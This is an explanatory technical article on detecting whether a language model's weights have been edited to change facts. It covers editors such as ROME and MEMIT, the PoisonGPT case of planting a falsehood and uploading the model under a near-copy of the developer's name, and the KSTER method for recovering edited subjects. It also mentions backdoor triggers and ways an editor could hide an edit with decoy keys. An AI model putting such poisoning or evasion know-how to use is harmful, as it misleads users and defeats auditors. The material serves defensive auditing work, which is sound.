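# Detecting whether a language model has been edited and identifying the altered facts

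## What a weight edit changes and what a detector must find

Knowledge editing is a family of techniques for changing a trained language model's answer to a particular factual question. An editing algorithm, or editor, alters a small part of the model's weights (the numbers set by training) so that the model gives a new answer to that question but still answers most others as before. Retraining a large model is expensive, whereas an edit can take seconds. People use edits to keep models up to date. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of replacing Olaf Scholz with Friedrich Merz as chancellor of Germany. Someone can also use an edit to plant a falsehood in a model and then pass the model on to others. Detecting knowledge edits means working out whether a model has been edited and, if possible, which fact the edit changed.

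*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced an editor called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Its opening demonstration edits GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. Examples on the project page show that the edit also affects related prompts. The edited model continues a prompt about travelling to the tower from Berlin as if the tower stood in Rome, and it lists places in Rome when given a prompt about nearby sights.

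Researchers write a fact of this kind as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, here (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object o with a new object o′. To see which object a model gives, researchers turn s and r into a prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and look at the most probable continuation. A successful edit also works for paraphrases of the prompt, but not in reverse. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the reversed statement need separate edits. A post on the forum LessWrong, *But is it really in Rome?*, reports many further limitations of the Eiffel Tower edit, based mostly on tests of the smaller model GPT-2.

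Ordinary tests give an auditor little chance of noticing one changed fact. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, under the original developer's name with one letter missing. The edited and original models differed by 0.1% in accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language. This result is weak evidence by itself, because there is no reason to expect a change about moon landings to affect a toxicity benchmark. Mithril Security, the company behind the work, was also about to launch a product for certifying where models come from, and a press account in the AI Incident Database calls the work partly a promotional stunt.

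The measurements in the ROME paper also suggest that a single edit does little damage. Meng and colleagues tested GPT-J on subjects close to the edited one, where damage is most likely. The model ranked the true answer above the planted one on 83.0% of prompts before editing and 78.9% after. However, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that when GPT-J was edited successively with facts from a sample of 2,000, its performance on neighbouring facts declined steadily and then collapsed. A falling benchmark score may therefore reveal that a model has had a great many successive edits, but it is unlikely to reveal a single edit.

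### From the subject to the answer

GPT-J and similar models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, the model holds one vector of activations for each token, called the token's hidden state. The layer adds to this vector in two ways. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. The MLP's first matrix expands the hidden state into a longer vector, a nonlinear function transforms that vector, and the second matrix, the MLP output matrix W, turns the result into what the MLP adds to the hidden state.

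ROME treats W as a store of key-value pairs, in which the key is the input vector k and the value is the output Wk. At the last token of "Eiffel Tower", attention has already gathered the whole name into the hidden state, so k identifies the tower and Wk encodes properties of it, including its city. One matrix can hold many such pairs because the keys of unrelated subjects point in different directions.

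The evidence for this picture comes from causal tracing, an experiment by Meng and colleagues. They ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) on 1,000 factual prompts that the model completed correctly. They then added random noise to the subject's tokens, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state from the clean run, and measured how much of the probability returned. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring MLP outputs over ten neighbouring layers at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention layers act later, copying the accumulated information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.

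The last token of the subject is not always decisive. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric, the state at "Mitsubishi" mattered rather than the state at "Electric".

### The ROME update

ROME changes W in a single middle layer, layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. It first computes the key by running the model on short random texts that end with the subject and averaging the vectors that enter W at the subject's last token. It then searches by gradient descent for a value v which, put in place of the MLP's output at that token, makes the model predict "Rome". A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were, so that the tower does not turn into something else along with changing its city. The last step writes the pair (k, v) into the matrix. In the notation of Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, the change is

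ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

and the edited matrix is W′ = W + ΔW. The letter r here stands for a vector and has nothing to do with the relation in the triple. It is the gap between the wanted and the current output, r = v − Wk. The symbol kᵀ is the key written as a row. C is the uncentred covariance of ordinary keys: a square matrix that records, for each pair of components, their average product over normal text. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 key vectors that they collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles. The denominator is a single number, and it makes the update close the gap exactly. Multiplying ΔW by k produces kᵀC⁻¹k in the numerator as well, the two cancel, and what remains is r, so W′k = Wk + r = v.

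The formula solves a constrained least-squares problem. Among all matrices that map k exactly to v, W′ has the smallest total squared error on the pairs the layer already stores, assuming W was itself the best fit to those pairs. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives ΔW C = Λkᵀ for some unknown vector Λ. Multiplying on the right by C⁻¹ gives ΔW = ΛkᵀC⁻¹, and substituting this into W′k = v gives Λ = r / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

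For another subject's key q, the update adds r multiplied by kᵀC⁻¹q / (kᵀC⁻¹k). This factor is 1 when q equals k and close to zero when the two keys have little in common after the correction by C, so most other answers hardly change.

ΔW has rank one because it is a column vector, r, multiplied by a row vector, kᵀC⁻¹, and then scaled. Each row is therefore a multiple of kᵀC⁻¹, and each column is a multiple of r. For a two-dimensional example, let C be diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so that ordinary keys have most of their size in the first component, and let k = (2, 1) and r = (2, −1). Then kᵀC⁻¹ is (0.5, 1), the denominator kᵀC⁻¹k is 2, and ΔW has the rows (0.5, 1) and (−0.25, −0.5). The second row is the first multiplied by −0.5. The product ΔWk is (2, −1), as required, while for the key (2, −1) the product is zero, so the output does not change.

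ROME can change every entry of the matrix slightly, so a search for a few unusual weights will not find the edit. However, the rows of ΔW share a direction that depends on the subject, and Sun and colleagues used this direction to recover edited subjects.

### MEMIT, AlphaEdit, MEND and MALMEN

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended ROME to edit thousands of facts at once. Its editor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several middle layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). In each layer, it collects the keys as columns of a matrix K and the gaps as columns of R, then sets ΔW = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹, which balances errors on the new facts against errors on the old ones. The rank of ΔW generally equals the number of edited facts. For a single fact, the formula is the same as ROME's with 1 added to the denominator.

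AlphaEdit starts from the same keys and gaps but projects the update so that it does not affect the keys of the knowledge to be preserved. Sun and colleagues say AlphaEdit is meant to keep general abilities from collapsing over long runs of edits. The projection also changes the trace that a detector must look for.

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are locate-and-edit methods. They use a formula to compute ΔW for middle layers that the user chooses beforehand. Meta-learning editors instead train a second network to produce the weight change. MEND starts from the gradient for the desired answer, which is the direction in which ordinary training would push the weights. Its second network takes this gradient as rank-one pieces and turns them into an update, typically to the last few layers. An edit then takes around a tenth of a second, compared with two seconds for ROME, but the second network must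 first be trained for hours or days.

MALMEN adapts this approach to large batches. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), which introduced the task of detecting knowledge edits, explains that weight changes computed for different facts can contradict one another and cancel out. MALMEN therefore solves a least-squares problem to find one combined change that works for all the facts in the batch.

Other editing methods leave the weights unchanged and add a module, such as a cache of new facts with a classifier that determines when to use it. *Has this Fact been Edited?* excludes these methods because removing the module undoes the edit. The paper leaves fine-tuning, the ordinary further training of a model on new data, to future work.

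### CounterFact and zsRE

Researchers take most of the facts they edit from two test sets. One is CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for the ROME paper. Each of its 21,919 records takes a true triple and replaces the object with a false one that fits the same relation. The unedited model usually gives the false object a low probability. Each record also contains two paraphrases of the prompt and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the true object. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, one of these ten might be about the Louvre, which the edited model should still place in Paris.

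The other set, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), is older and contains questions about real facts, with 244,173 training and 27,644 validation instances. Its edits mostly supply correct answers. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL correctly answered only 22.2% of the zsRE prompts that Meng and colleagues used, so many of these edits add a fact the model lacked, whereas a CounterFact edit usually overrides an answer the model already prefers. A detector may therefore perform differently on the two sets.

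### What the auditor asks and what the auditor holds

Edit detection covers four questions, and the research does not always keep them apart:

- Has anyone edited this model?
- Which layer did the edit change?
- Did an edit change this particular fact?
- Which fact did an edit change, when the auditor suspects none in particular?

The detector in *Has this Fact been Edited?* receives a pool of suspected facts and labels each as edited or unedited. The paper leaves detecting whether a model has been edited at all to future work. Youssef and colleagues object that assuming a ready list of suspected facts is highly impractical, and they set out to recover the new object o′ without one. Their objection is fair for a model of unknown origin, but it has less force when an auditor is worried about a narrow subject, such as a model's claims about one company or one election, and can write the list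 by hand.

None of the four questions is about truth, so a positive result shows that someone edited the model but not whether the new content is true. The edit naming Merz as chancellor was correct when someone made it, and an unedited model can repeat a falsehood from its training data.

How hard these questions are depends on what the auditor has. An auditor with the original weights can answer the first two by subtraction. The difference W′ − W is zero for every untouched matrix, so a nonzero difference shows that somebody changed the model, and where. Fine-tuning also leaves differences, often in many layers, and subtraction alone then can't single out an edit. The auditor must still identify the altered fact from the difference. Sun and colleagues study this case as an attack. Developers may edit a model to erase private data, and someone with both versions may be able to recover it.

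A reference model is a copy that the auditor knows to be free of the edit and can run alongside the suspect model, even if the auditor cannot inspect the copy's weights. The auditor gives both models the same prompts and compares their hidden states or outputs. In the most restricted version that Sun and colleagues consider, the auditor compares only the scores that each model assigns to possible next tokens. If none of the prompts involves the edited fact, the two models may look alike in any of these comparisons.

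A person who downloads a model from a public site may have only the edited model's weights. Youssef and colleagues formalise this case, in which the auditor has W′ and all the unaffected weights but neither W nor any part of the edited fact. The auditor therefore cannot compute ΔW and has to rely on regularities that an edit leaves in W′. The auditor can still run the model and examine its hidden states and output probabilities for any fact they think of testing.

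A commercial interface that returns only output probabilities gives an auditor the least information. *Has this Fact been Edited?* shows that a classifier can work from the 1,000 largest next-token probabilities, but it needs a prompt for each suspected fact, and the probabilities don't directly identify the edited layer. If the interface returns only text, the auditor would have to estimate the probabilities by sampling many answers to the same prompt, which the paper describes as possible in theory.

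Knowing the editing method also matters. The classifiers in *Has this Fact been Edited?* learn from examples produced by the same editing method they later have to detect, but an auditor with a suspicious downloaded model will rarely know which method was used.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose that an auditor runs a detector on 200 suspected facts, of which 50 are in truth edited, with this result:

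| | Flagged as edited | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Edited facts (50) | 40 | 10 |
| Unedited facts (150) | 15 | 135 |

Suppose a detector checks 200 facts, 50 of them edited, and flags 55, of which 40 are edited. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 40 out of 55, or 73%. Recall is the share of edited facts that the detector flags, 40 out of 50, or 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.727 × 0.8 / (0.727 + 0.8), or 76%. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower value, so a detector cannot get a high F1 score by flagging everything. The false positive rate is the share of unedited facts that the detector flags, 15 out of 150, or 10%.

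Recall is measured only on edited facts and the false positive rate only on unedited ones, but precision and F1 also depend on the share of edited facts among those the auditor tests. If the same detector is run on the same 50 edited facts mixed with 1,500 unedited ones, it still flags 40 of the 50, but it now also flags 150 unedited facts, and precision falls from 73% to 21%. An F1 score from a test with equal numbers of edited and unedited facts therefore overstates the detector's performance where edits are rare.

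Recall depends on which edits a study counts. *Has this Fact been Edited?* counts only successful edits, those where the model gives the new object in response to a paraphrased prompt. This is reasonable because a failed edit does little harm, but the resulting recall does not cover every attempt to alter a model.

Accuracy is usually the measure for identifying the edited layer or the altered fact. It is the share of edits for which a method names the right layer or the right object. Whether an accuracy is good depends on the number of possible answers. Random guessing finds the right layer among the 48 in GPT-2 XL about 2% of the time, but it chooses correctly between "edited" and "unedited" half the time on a balanced set. An accuracy of 60% would therefore be good for identifying the layer but poor for detecting whether an edit was made.

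## Comparing the suspect weights with the original weights

An auditor who has both versions of a model can start by comparing cryptographic digests of their files, which requires no knowledge of how the model works. A digest is a short string that a hash function computes from a file of any size, and changing a single bit of the file gives a different digest. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a tool for signing software, uses digests. The publisher signs the digest of a model's files, and the user recomputes the digest and checks it against the signature. A user who had compared digests of the PoisonGPT files with those from the original developer would have seen a mismatch.

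The mismatch would not have shown what had changed. A digest does not reflect the size of a change, so it cannot distinguish replacing one fact from retraining the whole model. The digest also changes when identical weights are saved in another file format or when the model is legitimately fine-tuned. After fine-tuning, the model has to be measured and signed again, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025). A valid signature does not guarantee that the weights are unedited, because a publisher can edit a model before signing it.

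Many people run a quantised copy of a model instead of the files the developer signed. The copy's weights are rounded to about 4 bits each so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such copies in the GGUF format. None recorded the compiler and processor settings used to make the files. These settings can cause tiny differences in floating-point arithmetic, which can change the scale the software picks for a block of weights and therefore the stored bytes. Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild the files in four repositories, but could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files they targeted from the published descriptions alone. Once they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact rounding recipe for each matrix, seven of eight files came out identical on an x86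 processor.

Even an identical rebuild shows only that nobody edited the weights during rounding. If the person who made the copy edited the 16-bit weights first and published those as well, the rebuild starts from edited weights and still matches. To catch this, an auditor has to use the developer's own checkpoint, as Liu and Tsai did for one repository.

### The location and rank of the difference

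When the digests differ, subtracting the original weights from the suspect ones shows which matrices changed. Differences confined to a few middle MLP output matrices suggest a locate-and-edit method, and differences only in the last few layers suggest MEND.

For locate-and-edit methods, the rank of ΔW (the number of its linearly independent rows) usually equals N, the number of edited facts. A difference of rank 37 in a few middle MLP output matrices would suggest 37 edits.

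This count can be too low when several edits concern the same subject. Sun and colleagues justify it by arguing that two different edits almost never share a key, but models like GPT-J process text from left to right, so the words after a subject cannot affect the subject's key. Two edits about the Eiffel Tower whose prompts both begin with its name can therefore have the same key and add only one to the rank, so the rank is better read as a count of edited subjects.

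GPT-J's MLP output matrices measure 4,096 by 16,384, so the rank of a difference cannot exceed 4,096, however many facts the editor writes. Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to write 10,000 zsRE facts into GPT-J, and the edited model recalled 96.7% of them.

Rounding can give the difference between the two stored matrices full rank even after a single edit. Model weights are commonly stored in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring numbers around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Saving an edited matrix in this format shifts its entries by up to half that gap, and these errors follow no low-rank pattern. The remedy is to compute the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the difference, which writes it as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size, and to count only the pieces whose sizes, called singular values, are clearly larger than the rest.

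A low rank does not prove an edit, because fine-tuning can also produce one. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, trains a low-rank addition to each matrix it adapts. If someone merges a LoRA adapter of rank 16 into a model, the differences have rank 16 at most, and rank alone cannot distinguish them from sixteen edits. The location of the changes may help, since people usually apply LoRA throughout a model. A better test is whether the rows of ΔW point towards the keys of particular subjects.

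### How KSTER recovers the edited subjects

Sun and colleagues turned this test into KSTER, a method they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They designed it as an attack, but it works equally well as an audit. The user needs the weights before and after the edit, the editor's formula, an estimate of the key covariance C, and a pool of candidate subjects.

The difficulty is that MEMIT's update, ΔW = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹, mixes the edited keys in K with two other things. R, which holds the gaps between wanted and current outputs, is unknown to the auditor. The inverse also contains K, so the auditor cannot simply undo it. Sun and colleagues get around this with the Woodbury identity, a standard formula for the inverse of a matrix plus a low-rank correction. Writing G for the small N × N matrix KᵀC⁻¹K, the identity gives

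(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹ = C⁻¹ − C⁻¹K(I + G)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

Multiplying on the left by Kᵀ turns the right-hand side into KᵀC⁻¹ − G(I + G)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹. The factor I − G(I + G)⁻¹ equals (I + G)⁻¹, so the whole update becomes

ΔW = R(I + G)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

Now C⁻¹ stands alone at the right-hand end, and multiplying by C removes it:

ΔWC = R(I + G)⁻¹Kᵀ

The rows of Kᵀ are the edited keys. R and G can only form weighted sums of these rows, so the row space of ΔWC lies in the span of the edited keys. If R and K both have rank N, the row space equals that span.

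The auditor then takes the SVD of ΔWC and keeps its first N right singular vectors. These are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the edited keys. Many sets of keys have the same span, so the auditor cannot identify the subjects from these vectors alone and has to test candidates.

To test a candidate, the auditor puts its name into a generic sentence such as "The mother tongue of {} is {}" and records the key q at the subject's last token. If V is the matrix whose columns are the N singular vectors, the score is

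ρ = ‖Vᵀq‖ / ‖q‖

This score is the length of the part of q that lies in the recovered space, divided by the full length of q. It equals 1 if q lies entirely in the space and 0 if q is perpendicular to it. KSTER ranks all the candidates by the score and returns the top N.

A generic sentence is good enough because keys depend mostly on the subject. Sun and colleagues placed ten names, among them Marie Curie and Alan Turing, in ten different sentences and found that each name produced very similar activations in all of them. They take both ΔW and the keys from the shallowest edited layer. No earlier layer has changed, so both versions of the model produce the same keys there.

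For ROME, which edits one fact, the space is a single line and the score is the absolute cosine similarity between q and the edited key. AlphaEdit needs a slightly different method because its update contains a projection matrix P, which removes the directions that the model's existing knowledge uses. The Woodbury identity gives ΔW = R(I + KᵀPK)⁻¹KᵀP, so the auditor takes the SVD of ΔW itself and applies P to each candidate key before scoring it. Sun and colleagues prove that the part of a key that P removes cannot be recovered from the update.

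### A worked example

For example, a layer might have three inputs and two outputs, with C equal to the identity matrix, an edited key k = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a gap r = (2, 0). Since k has length one, ROME's update is the rank-one matrix rkᵀ, with rows (1.2, 1.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Multiplying this update by C leaves it unchanged, and its SVD has one nonzero singular value, 2, with right singular vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is k.

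The auditor has three candidates. In the generic sentence, the true subject has the key (0.6, 0.8, 0.1), slightly different from the key used in the edit. Its dot product with the singular vector is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, its length is √1.01, and its score is about 0.995. The other two candidates have the keys (1, 0, 0), which scores 0.6, and (0.8, −0.6, 0), which scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so KSTER picks the true subject.

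Multiplying by C matters when keys are larger in some directions than in others. Suppose C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and the edited key is (2, 1). The rows of ΔW then point along (0.5, 1). Without the correction, the true key would score 0.8 and an unrelated key (1, 2) would score 1. Multiplying by C turns the direction back to (2, 1), so the true key scores 1 and the unrelated key scores 0.8.

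### How often it finds the right subjects

Sun and colleagues tested KSTER on GPT-J, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Using facts from CounterFact and zsRE, they made edits one at a time with ROME and in batches of 10, 50 or 100 with MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The candidate pool contained the subjects of the first 2,000 records in the test set, which also supplied the edits.

On Llama3-8B-Instruct with CounterFact, KSTER found at least 99% of the edited subjects at every batch size for both MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Across all models and both test sets, average recall for these editors ranged from 93% to 100%. Picking 100 of 2,000 subjects at random would find about 5% of the edited ones. KSTER returns as many subjects as there are edits in these tests, so precision equals recall, and 99% recall on 100 edits means the list includes about one unedited subject.

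For ROME, recall was 100% throughout, but this result has the least support because each figure averages five runs with one edit each.

A pool of 2,000 candidates is small for an auditor who doesn't know what was changed, so Sun and colleagues enlarged it with names from the film database IMDb. With 100 MEMIT edits on Llama3-8B-Instruct, recall on CounterFact fell only from 99% to 96% when the pool grew to 10 million. However, the added names were all of one kind. CounterFact also contains places, companies and works, and a pool of millions of similar places might be harder to rank.

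The method also works with a poor estimate of C. The default estimate used 100,000 Wikipedia samples, but on Llama3-8B-Instruct, recall on MEMIT edits leveled off by 100 samples, whether the text came from Wikipedia or from two other collections. For AlphaEdit, 10 samples were enough. An auditor can therefore estimate C by running the original model on ordinary text, without needing the editor's own copy.

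Sun and colleagues also prove that KSTER returns exactly the right subjects under certain conditions, one of which is that every edited subject's key lies closer to the recovered space than every unedited subject's key. This condition nearly assumes the conclusion, so the experiments are better evidence that the ranking works. The proof is more useful for showing that a small enough error in C narrows the gap between edited and unedited subjects without closing it.

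In another test, Sun and colleagues applied two to ten successive batches of 100 edits and gave KSTER only the total change. Recall stayed between 94% and 100% because, in MEMIT's algebra, each further update adds keys to the span without removing the old ones. However, ten batches make 1,000 edits, so if the pool still held 2,000 subjects, random selection would find half of the edited ones.

More edits also make the score less informative. In GPT-J, where keys have 16,384 components, a randomly oriented key would score about √(100/16,384), or 0.08, against the space left by 100 edits, and about 0.5 against a space of 4,096 dimensions. Real keys are not randomly oriented, but the trend should be similar. With about 10,000 edits, the recovered space can no longer contain all the edited keys.

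### Finding the question that changed

An auditor who knows that an edit concerned the Eiffel Tower still doesn't know whether it changed the tower's city, architect or height. KSTER's prompt-recovery stage tries a pool of candidate prompts on each recovered subject and compares the two models' uncertainty about the next token, measured by Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over all possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when a model assigns all the probability to one token and high when many tokens are about equally likely.

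An editor pushes the model towards near-certainty about the new answer, so entropy should fall sharply on the edited prompt. Sun and colleagues score each prompt by the relative reduction,

(H_before − H_after) / (H_after + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that one prompt's entropy falls from 2.0 to 0.1 and another's from 3.5 to 1.4. The second has the larger drop, 2.1 against 1.9, but its score is only 1.5, while the first scores 19. Dividing by the final entropy favours prompts on which the edited model has become very sure of itself.

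Once the auditor has the subject and the prompt, they can easily find the two objects by giving the prompt to both models. The original model completes it with the old answer o, and the suspect model with the new answer o′.

The pool in the main experiments held 1,000 prompts. The headline result on Llama3-8B-Instruct with CounterFact is 88% semantic similarity, which is the average similarity between the true prompt and the five highest-ranked candidates, as measured by a model that compares sentence meanings. KSTER ranked the true prompt first only about half the time. The table gives the results, in per cent, for batches of 100 MEMIT edits and includes a comparison method that finds subjects from the models' outputs alone.

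| Test set and model | Subjects found from weights | Subjects found from outputs | True prompt ranked first | True prompt in top 20 | Old answer recovered first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT-J | 95 | 88 | 50 | 99 | 35 |
| CounterFact, Llama3-8B | 99 | 68 | 51 | 94 | 32 |
| CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B | 94 | 59 | 47 | 97 | 33 |
| zsRE, GPT-J | 99 | 92 | 32 | 83 | 28 |
| zsRE, Llama3-8B | 99 | 69 | 33 | 76 | 7 |
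| zsRE, Qwen2.5-7B | 98 | 58 | 8 | 55 | 25 |

KSTER is very good at finding the subject of an edit but much less reliable at finding the exact prompt, as the large gap between the subject and prompt columns shows. This may matter less to an auditor than to an attacker, because a person can check 20 prompts per subject by hand.

The original model adds rather little to prompt recovery. Sun and colleagues also tried choosing the prompt with the lowest entropy in the edited model alone. On Llama3-8B-Instruct with CounterFact, this ranked the true prompt first 35% of the time, compared with 51% for the full method. The gap was smaller for the top-20 figures (92% compared with 94%) and the similarity scores (87% compared with 88%). The original weights are much more important for finding the subject.

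In one failure, the edit concerned where the metal band Anaal Nathrakh was created. The true prompt ranked 17th, behind prompts about headquarters and places of development, apparently because the edit had made the model treat the band as something with a location in general. In a smaller group of failures, the true prompt ranked between 700th and 1,000th out of 1,000, and entropy had risen after the edit. Sun and colleagues attribute this rise to edits that conflict with the statistics in C, so that the new answer becomes more probable without the model becoming confident.

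The output-only method in the table gives both models the generic sentence for each candidate subject and picks the subjects whose next-token probabilities changed most. On GPT-J, it performs about as well as KSTER for small batches but falls behind as batches grow. It did worst on 100 AlphaEdit edits, finding 43% to 45% of the subjects on Llama3-8B-Instruct and 51% to 55% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On GPT-J it still found at least 86%.

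### What the auditor has to know beforehand

KSTER returns the N best candidates even if all of them are poor. If the edited subject is missing from the pool, an unedited one takes its place, so an auditor should look at the scores as well as the ranking. A best score of 0.6 on a rank-one difference would suggest that the edited subject is not in the pool. Large pools are less likely to omit it, and they take little compute because each candidate needs only one run through the first layers of the model.

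The auditor must also know the form of the update. This requirement is fairly mild for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, because the calculation has only two versions and the auditor can try both. It is more restrictive for MEND and MALMEN, whose updates come from a trained network. The step that removes C has no justification for these updates, and Sun and colleagues tested neither method. An editor who expects this analysis can also mix decoy keys into the update.

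Every weight difference in these experiments came from an actual edit, so the results don't give a false positive rate for other kinds of change, such as a merged LoRA adapter. KSTER would still return a list of names for an adapter, but it is not known whether any of the scores would be high enough to mislead an auditor.

### When the reference is not the exact parent

This comparison assumes that the auditor subtracts the exact model the editor started from, and that nobody has changed the weights since the edit. The starting model can be hard to identify. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that by July 2025 Hugging Face offered more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B alone. If someone edited one of these and the auditor subtracts the original Llama-2, the result is the sum of the fine-tuning and the edit. If most matrices instead differ by exactly zero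 and only a few middle ones do not, the auditor has almost certainly found the right starting model.

Fine-tuning after the edit is a worse problem because even the exact parent of the edited model no longer helps. Subtracting the parent's weights now gives ΔW plus every change from fine-tuning. The rank of this difference no longer indicates the number of edits, and its largest components may be unrelated to them.

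Zhong and Raghunathan took the SVD of the differences between fine-tuned models and their base models, kept the 20 leading directions from each of two matrices per layer, and flagged any input whose activations aligned unusually strongly with one of them. On models with backdoors, which misbehave when a prompt contains a secret trigger, this caught 93% to 100% of the triggered responses with a false positive rate below 1%. On three models fine-tuned to forget a topic, it detected between 36% and 95% of the prompts about that topic. The leading directions thus reflect what the training was mainly about, so a single edited fact might not be among them if the model was also fine-tuned for something else.

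Several studies have measured whether edits still work after fine-tuning. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) compared 254 combinations of model, editor and training method and found that the results varied widely. For 1,000 zsRE facts edited into GPT-J with MEMIT, LoRA fine-tuning lowered the success rate from 99% to 85%, while full fine-tuning hardly changed it. For AlphaEdit on Llama2, LoRA lowered it from 93% to 50%. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that models retained ROME and MEMIT edits less well than the facts they had learned in training, about 80% of which survived.

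These are measurements of behaviour, which is a poor guide to what remains in the weights. Cheng and colleagues made 100 AlphaEdit edits to Llama2 and then fine-tuned only the layers that the editor had not touched. The edits' success rate fell from 96% to 72%, although fine-tuning had not changed the edited matrices. Subtracting the original weights from those matrices would still recover the editor's update, ΔW, exactly, including for edits that had stopped working. An edit can also keep working while a large fine-tuning change obscures it in the weight difference.

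Cheng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning moved activations much further than editing did across all layers, and in a direction nearly perpendicular to the edit's. If the same holds for the weights, the two changes may be separable, and an auditor could score candidate subjects against each large direction of the weight difference. This is a guess, because Cheng and colleagues did not measure the rank or directions of the weight differences.

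Merging an edited model with its unedited parent by averaging their weights leaves a difference of ΔW/2 from the parent. This has the same rank and row space as ΔW, so KSTER would recover the same subjects even if the halved edit no longer changed the answer. Averaging the edited model with a different fine-tuned model also adds half of that model's fine-tuning difference, which again introduces directions that compete with the edit's.

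Quantisation changes almost every weight, but the errors are more like noise than like an edit. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) combined batches of 50 edits to Llama-3 8B with quantisation to between 8 and 2 bits. The edits worked less well as compression increased, and the decline was steepest between 4 and 2 bits. They, too, measured the model's answers rather than its weights.

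A rough calculation suggests that a strong edit could remain visible after rounding. Suppose that rounding adds independent errors with standard deviation σ to one of GPT-J's 4,096 × 16,384 matrices. The overall size of this noise, measured as the square root of its summed squares, is about 8,192σ. Random matrix theory gives a largest singular value of only about σ(√4,096 + √16,384), or 192σ, because the noise is spread over thousands of directions. A rank-one edit is confined to a single direction, so it would stand out if it were larger than 192σ, which is just over 2% of the overall noise. This threshold is about 0.55 for a 4-bit format with steps of 0.01, compared with 0.007 for bfloat16 weights around 0.02. These numbers are only a guide, because real quantisation errors are not fully independent and some methods deliberately make them offset one another.

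An auditor who knows the quantisation recipe can avoid most of the noise by quantising the original in the same way and comparing the two compressed files. Liu and Tsai studied how much tampering could go unnoticed among the differences between honest builds. They found that random flips of stored values could change up to 0.2% of the weights and still pass as ordinary variation. Their statistics also did not detect a targeted change to the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. A ROME update differs from both kinds of tampering because it shifts a whole matrix slightly in one direction. Looking for that shared direction in the differences between the two files may work better than counting changed values, but this would need a separate experiment.

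## Comparing activations and outputs with a reference model

Subtracting weights is less useful when someone has implanted a fact by fine-tuning. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model generates thousands of documents that assert a false claim, and the target model then trains on them as if they were ordinary text. This training usually changes many layers, and the auditor has no editing formula to invert. The auditor can instead run the suspect model and a reference model on the same text and compare their hidden states or outputs.

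The text used for the comparison does not have to mention the implanted fact. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that after a model is trained on many documents about one subject, the difference between its activations and the reference model's carries a trace of that subject, even at the start of random web pages.

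### Activation differencing step by step

The method starts with 10,000 samples of ordinary text. Both models read each one, and the auditor records the hidden states in the middle layer at the first five token positions. For each position j, the auditor then computes

δⱼ = average of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)

where h′ⱼ is the suspect's hidden state and hⱼ is the reference model's. Averaging removes the part of the difference that varies from text to text. If three texts give the differences (0.5, 1.1), (−0.6, 0.9) and (0.1, 1.0), the average is (0, 1.0). The first component cancels out, and what remains is a shift that the fine-tuning adds whatever the text is about.

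The logit lens is the simplest tool for turning δⱼ into words. It treats δⱼ as a hidden state and applies the model's final step, which converts it into scores for possible next tokens. Minder and colleagues got better results from Patchscope, which gives the suspect model a prompt with a pattern of repetition. Several words each appear twice, joined by an arrow, and a lone question mark follows them. Patchscope replaces the hidden state at the question mark with a scaled copy of δⱼ, so the model tends to continue with words related to δⱼ. The result depends on the scale, so Minder and colleagues tried 30 values and had a language model choose the one that gave the most coherent set of words.

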